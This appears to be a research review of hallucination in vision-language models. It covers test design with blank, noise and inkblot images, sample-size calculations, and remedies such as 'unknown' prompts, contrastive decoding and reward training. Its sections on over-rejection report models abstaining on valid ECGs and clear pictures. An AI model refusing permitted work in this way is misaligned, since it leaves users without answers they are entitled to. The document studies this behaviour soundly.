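Researchers have already tried most of these steps separately. Fauzan and Surya's fog study used a graded series, and Chen and colleagues used matched controls to calculate selectivity.

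Ye and colleagues generated new pairs of pictures that differ in a single fact. One pair asks for the horizontal position of the lowest point on a chart, which is −1 in one picture and 6 in the other. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both pictures, so one that ignores them and gives the same answer twice scores zero. Pairs in which only one picture contains an object would have the same advantage, and would also let researchers separate a model's sensitivity from its criterion.

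In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models matching images, unrelated images from the same field, unrelated images from another field, and black images. They report mirage rates of 57.3 to 75.0 per cent with an ordinary prompt. But they divided unsupported answers by all inputs, including the quarter with a matching image, so the rate could not exceed 75 per cent. Among the unrelated and black images alone, the rates are 76 to 100 per cent. A better test should report the rate separately for each kind of image.

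A better test should also report results for each prompt wording separately. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) had models rate the concreteness of words with no image, a white image, noise, a suitable picture or a picture meant for another word. It averaged the ratings across five wordings. In a test for unsupported readings, an average could hide a serious problem. LLaVA-1.5, for example, was strongly selective for face-like objects with only one of Chen and colleagues' three wordings.

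Repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary when the input stays the same. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) tested models that choose actions from camera images. When Kimi K3 received the same real image again, it repeated its decision only 21 per cent of the time. It made the same decision for a blank image 23 per cent of the time, so its different decisions for the blank image don't show that it relied on the real one. MiniCPM-V 4.5 always repeated its decision for the same image and never made that decision for a blank one, which is much clearer evidence that the image mattered.

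A better test needs human answers for comparison, because some pictures of noise or ink resemble something by chance. Guo and colleagues had 20 people answer the same open questions as the models and say whether they were sure. The people were right 94 per cent of the time when sure and 86 per cent when unsure. For structureless images, people and models would need closely matched instructions, because the number of faces students reported in noise in Rieth and colleagues' study depended strongly on the circumstances.

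Automated judges could help with the scoring, but people would need to check their scores. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) compared two automated judges with people who labelled the answers without knowing which condition they came from. Both judges overestimated how often the models produced mirages.

Researchers could create a form-quality score for the new inkblots by having each person or model mark the part of the blot they are describing. Judges would rate how well the answer fits that part from 0 to 3, then rate the same answer against a randomly chosen blot. Suppose "two waiters lifting a pot" gets a 3 for its own blot and a 0 for the random one, while "a bat" gets a 3 for both. Both answers reasonably describe their own blots, but only the first is evidence that the answer depended on that particular blot.

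### How many images are enough

A test can easily be too small to detect rare false alarms. Suppose a model describes n structureless images without a single one. If its true false-alarm rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this probability 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

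| Images without a false alarm | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For larger tests, 3 divided by the number of images gives almost the same result. SmolVLM correctly described all 20 plain patches in Chen and colleagues' study, but it might still invent something for as many as one in seven of them. If a model gave one false alarm in 300 images, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1.6 per cent.

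The calculation assumes that the images are independent. Asking about 20 images 15 times each produces 300 answers but little information about how the model would respond to other images. Similarly, 300 identical black pictures count as one image, which is why the proposed patches have different colours.

Comparing models may require more images. A test needs about 430 images per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between false-alarm rates of 5 and 10 per cent, assuming the usual 5 per cent significance level and different images for each model.

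The proposed test has 3,300 images: 1,500 versions of the scenes, 1,200 twins, 300 inkblots and 300 patches. Each image comes with two kinds of question in three wordings, so each model would give 19,800 answers, plus 7,920 repeats and the answers to questions without images. A program could collect these, but one person could not reasonably answer every question. Each person would see a small share of the images, with only one wording for each, so that earlier questions about an image could not suggest an answer.

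## Ways to reduce unsupported readings

The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to make a model require stronger evidence before it reports anything, but it will then also miss more of what is there. The table shows this for two imaginary observers looking for faces, using the same bell curves as the earlier example of Anna and Ben.

| Threshold for saying "yes" | False alarms, either observer | Hits, d′ = 1 | Hits, d′ = 2 |
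|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% | 98% |
| 1 | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| 2 | 2% | 16% | 50% |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 2 removes nearly all the false alarms, but the less sensitive observer then misses 84 per cent of the real faces. Only higher sensitivity can lower false alarms without losing hits. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) distinguishes hallucinations caused by poor sensitivity from those caused by a lenient criterion. Researchers need to report hits as well as false alarms to show whether a method has changed sensitivity or the criterion.

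Changing a prompt often shifts only a model's criterion (how readily it gives a particular answer), not its ability to tell cases apart (d′). In *Represented but misread* (2026), language models judged whether texts were written by AI after the prompt told them that either 20 or 80 per cent were. Most models were more willing to answer "AI" when given the higher figure. On average, the criterion moved by 1.19, while d′ changed by only 0.14 and in no consistent direction.

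### Permission to answer "unknown"

Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, tested a simple remedy, telling the model that it may decline to answer. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, damaged them with noise, blur and other effects, and asked six VLMs to sort them into ten categories such as "cat" and "truck". When the prompt asked only for a category, accuracy fell sharply as the noise increased, although some of the larger models already refused to classify the worst images. The researchers then told the models to return "unknown" if an image was very ambiguous. With this instruction, the models declined more often as the noise increased, and their accuracy on the images they did classify was much higher, in several settings almost perfect.

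Allowing a model to answer "unknown" can raise its accuracy on the images it answers while reducing the number it identifies correctly. Suppose a model correctly identifies 700 of 1,000 noisy photographs. When allowed to answer "unknown", it does so for 400 of them and gets 590 of the other 600 right. Its accuracy on answered images rises from 70 to 98 per cent, but it correctly identifies 110 fewer photographs.

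Two further tests by Wang and Nalisnick show this drawback more directly. The first used 1,800 photographs that belonged to the ten categories and 1,200 that did not. In the second, the models had to classify 1,000 electrocardiograms (ECGs) as normal or abnormal and reject 500 drawings of random lines. When the smallest Qwen model was not allowed to decline, it labeled one of these drawings a normal ECG and described heartbeat waves in it, but when allowed to decline, it answered "unknown" and described the picture as resembling a geometric figure. The next table gives the share of each kind of image that the models rejected, calculated from the study's precision and recall.

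| Model | Photographs outside the categories | Photographs inside them | Random lines | Real ECGs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 72% | 0% | 31% | 7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 76% | 2% | 99% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 78% | 0% | 100% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97% | 1% | 97% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 99% | 2% | 100% | 76% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 2% | 100% | 89% |

Allowing models to decline did little harm to performance on ordinary photographs. With ECGs, the two models that were best at rejecting unsuitable photographs also rejected most of the valid recordings, which Wang and Nalisnick call over-rejection. But the prompt also allowed "unknown" for a signal that the model could not classify, and "unknown" is the correct answer from a general-purpose model that can't read ECGs, even though such a model is useless for reading them.

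Asking for a description first improved sensitivity in some older models. Qwen2 7B rejected 22 per cent of the photographs outside the categories when it had to answer with no reasoning, and 92 per cent when it had to caption the picture first. With captioning, it also rejected less than 1 per cent of the valid photographs. It therefore rejected more unsuitable photographs and fewer valid ones than in the table, so captioning did more than make it cautious. GPT-4o-mini rejected 97 or 98 per cent of the unsuitable photographs whichever way it had to answer.

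Some instructions increase unsupported readings. In their ordinary prompt, Miah and colleagues told models to answer directly without an explanation and to give only the letter for multiple-choice questions. A model that follows this instruction cannot report that the image is blank.

### When permission doesn't help

Giving models the option to answer "unknown" barely helped when they classified pictures of galaxies. Wang and Nalisnick used 5,000 images that volunteers had already sorted by shape, and measured each image's ambiguity by how much the volunteers disagreed. The models' accuracy fell as disagreement rose. The researchers suggest that the models lack the knowledge of galaxies needed to recognise which ones are hard to classify.

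They also propose a way to predict such failures without knowing the right answers. A program asks the model for 20 captions of the same image, drawing words at random, and converts each caption into a vector that represents its meaning. Then

caption diversity = 1 − average cosine similarity between pairs of captions

If three captions have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their diversity is 0.2. For the damaged photographs, diversity rose with the amount of damage and was higher for the images that the models declined to classify. For the galaxies, diversity stayed the same no matter how much the volunteers disagreed. A hospital or observatory could therefore collect some clear and some unclear images and check whether diversity rises on the unclear ones. Giving the model permission to decline should work only if diversity rises.

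This rule is based on only two kinds of image, and a strong language prior could make it fail, as it could with Visual Semantic Entropy. If a model describes the same imaginary person in every sample, caption diversity will be low even though every caption is false.

### Contrastive decoding

Other methods leave the prompt alone and change how the system picks each word. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, started from the observation that noise pushes a model towards its language prior. As they added noise to a picture of a black banana, for example, "yellow" and "green" became more likely answers. They reasoned that a system could run the model on a noisy copy of the image, see which words it favours there, and mark those words down:

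new score = (1 + α) × score with the image − α × score with the noisy copy

The scores are the numbers that softmax turns into probabilities, and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a photograph shows a child on a beach carrying a folded towel, and the model is choosing between "surfboard" and "towel". With α = 1, the calculation is:

| Word | Score with the image | Score with the noisy copy | New score |
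|---|---|---|---|
| surfboard | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 × 2.0 − 2.0 = 2.0 |
| towel | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.5 |

The original scores give "surfboard" a probability of 62 per cent. The new scores give "towel" 62 per cent, because only "towel" depended on the details that the noise destroyed.

The same formula can make an error worse if something in the picture caused it, as in pareidolia. Suppose the folded towel is shaped a little like a surfboard, and noise hides the shape, so that both words score 1.0 on the noisy copy. The new scores are then 3.0 for "surfboard" and 2.0 for "towel", and the probability of the false answer rises from 62 to 73 per cent. For pure static, the correction should do almost nothing, because the two sets of scores will be nearly equal. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes some later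 versions that compare the image with no image at all. These strengthen whatever the image contributes, whether or not it is correct.

Leng and colleagues reported higher POPE scores for all three models they tested. On the hardest version with MSCOCO photographs, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 79.0 to 80.9 per cent. But its precision and recall imply that hits rose from 73 to 83 per cent and that false alarms, the reports of absent objects that the method was meant to reduce, rose from 15 to 22 per cent. In signal detection terms, sensitivity (d′) hardly changed, from 1.65 to 1.75, while the criterion moved from 0.22 to −0.09, meaning that the model became more willing to say an object was present. InstructBLIP's results look better, since its false alarms fell from 27 to 20 per cent while its hits stayed at 79 per cent.

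However, the comparison was with answers drawn at random according to their probabilities, which is a poor way to answer yes-or-no questions. The method also discards any word less than a tenth as probable as the top one. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, give an example in which LLaVA-1.5, asked about an absent phone, assigns a probability of 91.2 per cent to "no" and 8.8 per cent to "yes". Random drawing therefore gives the wrong answer 8.8 per cent of the time. Since 8.8 is less than a tenth of 91.2, the discard rule removes "yes" and prevents the error without using the noisy copy.

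Yin and colleagues compared contrastive decoding with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. On one set of POPE questions, LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding answered "yes" 39 per cent of the time, although half the correct answers were "yes". Contrastive decoding raised this share to 46 per cent and accuracy from 87.1 to 88.6 per cent. On another set, where the model already said "yes" too often, contrastive decoding raised the share from 54 to 63 per cent, and accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78.0 per cent. Noisy images mostly made the model answer "no", so marking down the answers it gave to them favoured "yes". Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the question produced gains of a similar size on the first set.

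In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that contrastive decoding pushed 96.5 per cent of 257 false "yes" answers from LLaVA-1.5 further towards "yes". It pushed them nearly as far as it pushed the correct ones. Adding one well-chosen constant to every answer's score, without using a noisy copy of the image, gave an accuracy of 86.9 per cent, compared with 85.5 for greedy decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods they tested. The table shows the share of captions that mentioned at least one absent object, as measured by CHAIR.

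| How the system picks words | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random drawing | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Random drawing with the one-tenth rule | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding did best on every model and needs one run instead of two. CHAIR doesn't count what a caption leaves out, so the figures don't show whether any of these methods made captions less complete. The detailed analysis of "yes" answers covers only one old model, but the two studies agree closely. The evidence now favours the explanation that contrastive decoding mostly changes the criterion for answering "yes" and the way words are sampled, although *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, still describes it as effective against false objects.

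### Training with noise

Retraining can change how a model handles weak evidence. The corrections by Lin and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, described earlier, adjust the encoder's output without retraining. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Adaptively Constraining Information Flow*, Bai, Guo and colleagues (2025) retrained only the projector. They found that false objects tended to appear when the projected image vectors were very similar to a few particular words and much less similar to the rest. Their method adds random noise to the vectors during training, with more noise when the similarity is concentrated this way, so that the projector relies less on irrelevant details. They report improvements on two tests of false objects. Both tests used images with recognizable content, so it is unclear whether the method would help with inkblots or static.

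Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, used noise to teach models to state lower confidence when an object is hard to see. For each training question, a program finds the object in question, traces its outline and adds noise only inside it. The number of noise steps depends on the confidence c, in per cent, that the model should learn to state:

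steps = maximum × (1 − c/100)

With a maximum of 1,000 steps, a target of 70 per cent means 300 steps of noise. The model first learns to reproduce the targets, then to prefer each target to its opposite, such as 70 per cent to 30 per cent.

After training, all four models were better calibrated on POPE, though often only slightly. On the hardest version, the calibration error fell from 0.18 to 0.13 for InternVL2 and from 0.48 to a still very large 0.39 for Qwen2-VL. One likely reason for the remaining error is that the confidence targets are arbitrary. A dog under half the maximum noise gets a target of 50 per cent even if the model can still recognise such dogs 95 per cent of the time.

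Zhao and colleagues also measured how often the answer with the highest stated confidence was correct. For Qwen2-VL, training raised this from 4 to 72 per cent. Guessing between "yes" and "no" would be right about half the time, so the initial 4 per cent suggests that the original model often gave tied or unusable confidence scores. Part of the gain may come from learning to give usable ones. Training did not improve calibration when the noise was added to the whole picture, so it is doubtful that it would help with pictures made entirely of static.

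### Training on ambiguous and missing evidence

A sharp picture can also be ambiguous. *HumblePRM* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) gives the example of unlabelled capsules that could be vitamins or illegal drugs. A user who asks how to store them needs to be told that the picture doesn't show which they are. A reward based only on the model's final answer can't distinguish between misdescribing the capsules and describing them correctly but then assuming they are vitamins.

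The researchers therefore had the model answer in three steps, first describing the picture (perception), then judging whether the evidence is sufficient (calibration), and then responding. They used 3,000 written examples to train a small reward model to mark each step as right or wrong. Half of the examples concerned ambiguous pictures, which the researchers made by asking image generators for scenes that a viewer could not resolve. In half of all the examples, either the description or the judgment was deliberately wrong. The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-2B by reinforcement learning on 2,500 other pictures and questions, rewarding it for each good step. For comparison, they trained a second version with a reward model that was trained on the same examples but marked only the final response.

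The main test used 931 ambiguous pictures and questions that three leading models had selected from an existing collection. An answer counted as correct only if the model declined to answer because the picture was unclear. The original model did this 49 per cent of the time, the version rewarded for final responses 48 per cent and the version rewarded for each step 62 per cent. Accuracy on clear pictures rose from 47 per cent to 55 per cent with final-response rewards and 54 per cent with step-by-step rewards. For the larger Gemma 4 E4B, step-by-step rewards produced a smaller gain on the ambiguous pictures, from 59 to 64 per cent.

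Reddy and colleagues also measured how often models abstained unnecessarily. They used different scoring rules, so the figures in the next table differ from those above. The sensitivities in the last column come from the hit and false-alarm rates, where a hit is abstaining on an ambiguous picture and a false alarm is abstaining on a clear, safe one.

| Model and training | Abstained, ambiguous | Abstained, clear and safe | d′ |
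|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 21.8% | 0.3% | 2.0 |
| Qwen, final response rewarded | 72.5% | 11.7% | 1.8 |
| Qwen, each step rewarded | 91.1% | 4.8% | 3.0 |
| Gemma, original | 12.1% | 0.2% | 1.8 |
| Gemma, final response rewarded | 28.5% | 1.3% | 1.7 |
| Gemma, each step rewarded | 38.8% | 1.8% | 1.8 |

Rewarding only the final response made Qwen abstain more often but no better at telling which pictures called for it. Rewarding each step made it abstain more often and also improved this ability, called sensitivity. For Gemma, both kinds of training mainly changed the criterion, which is how readily it abstained. The sensitivities of both models before training are rough estimates because they abstained on so few clear pictures.

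Qwen's improvement may also be partly due to the style of the pictures. The ambiguous pictures used in training and testing all came from image generators, while the clear ones came from existing collections, so a model could learn to abstain when a picture looks generated. The team used three generators to keep the model from relying on any single generator's style, but it could still rely on features that all generated pictures share. GPT-5.4 both scored the answers and helped select the ambiguous pictures, and no people checked the labels. Declining to answer is the safest response to a question about unidentified pills, but for an inkblot or a duck-rabbit drawing, giving the possible readings would be more useful.

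Training can also target blank and mismatched images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* trains a model to distinguish the right image for a question from wrong ones, then to decline when the image doesn't match. Across ten base models, this reduced the mirage rate on invalid images from 45–88 per cent to 3–18 per cent. No mirages remained on blank images. The rest occurred with real images of the right kind, such as a chest X-ray of a different patient, where nothing looks out of place. The trained models also declined some questions about valid images.

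### Checks outside the model

A program can check that an image has arrived before the model answers. It should examine the file rather than the model's text, because Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the descriptions models wrote in their reasoning with and without an image. The program can confirm that the file opens and that its pixels are not all nearly the same colour. It could also detect pure static by testing whether neighbouring pixels are related, as they are in almost any photograph. These checks take almost no compute and won't reject real images if the limits are set generously, but they can't detect a scan of the wrong patient or an inkblot.

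A second check is to ask the same question about a blank image and compare the answers. B-Clean uses answers given without images to remove questions from a benchmark, and an application could use them to flag doubtful answers. If a model reports pneumonia for both the patient's X-ray and a blank image, the X-ray may have contributed nothing. The check doubles the number of runs and flags some correct answers, since the answer a question suggests is often right. It also misses errors caused by something in the image, such as when a model calls a socket a person but describes a blank image correctly.

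Developers can also use blank images to test automatic hallucination detectors. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) kept each caption and its labels but replaced the picture with a blank one, which should make a detector that relies on the picture perform much worse. Detectors based on token probabilities fell almost to chance, but some others performed about as well as before with certain models. Those detectors seemed to rely on a word's position in the caption rather than on the picture.

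The system can then pass unclear cases to a person. If the model's confidence is well calibrated, it should do this whenever

(1 − confidence) × cost of an error > cost of a human check

If an error costs 100 times as much as a check, a person should check any answer for which the model's confidence is below 99 per cent. This rule fails when confidence stays high without evidence, as it did for most of the models on the blank images in the fog study.

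Human checks also take time. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pictures are ambiguous and a model abstains at the rates in the table for Qwen with step-by-step rewards. A reviewer would see about 46 ambiguous pictures and 46 clear ones, so half of the work would be unnecessary, and the model would answer four ambiguous pictures without review. At the original model's rates, the reviewer would see 13 or 14 pictures, but about 39 ambiguous ones would go unreviewed. Reddy and colleagues point out that giving a reason for abstaining, such as "the capsules have no label", makes a case easier to resolve, because the user may be able to send a better photograph. Reviewers should look at the picture before they read the model's answer, since people who expect to find a pattern are more likely to report one.
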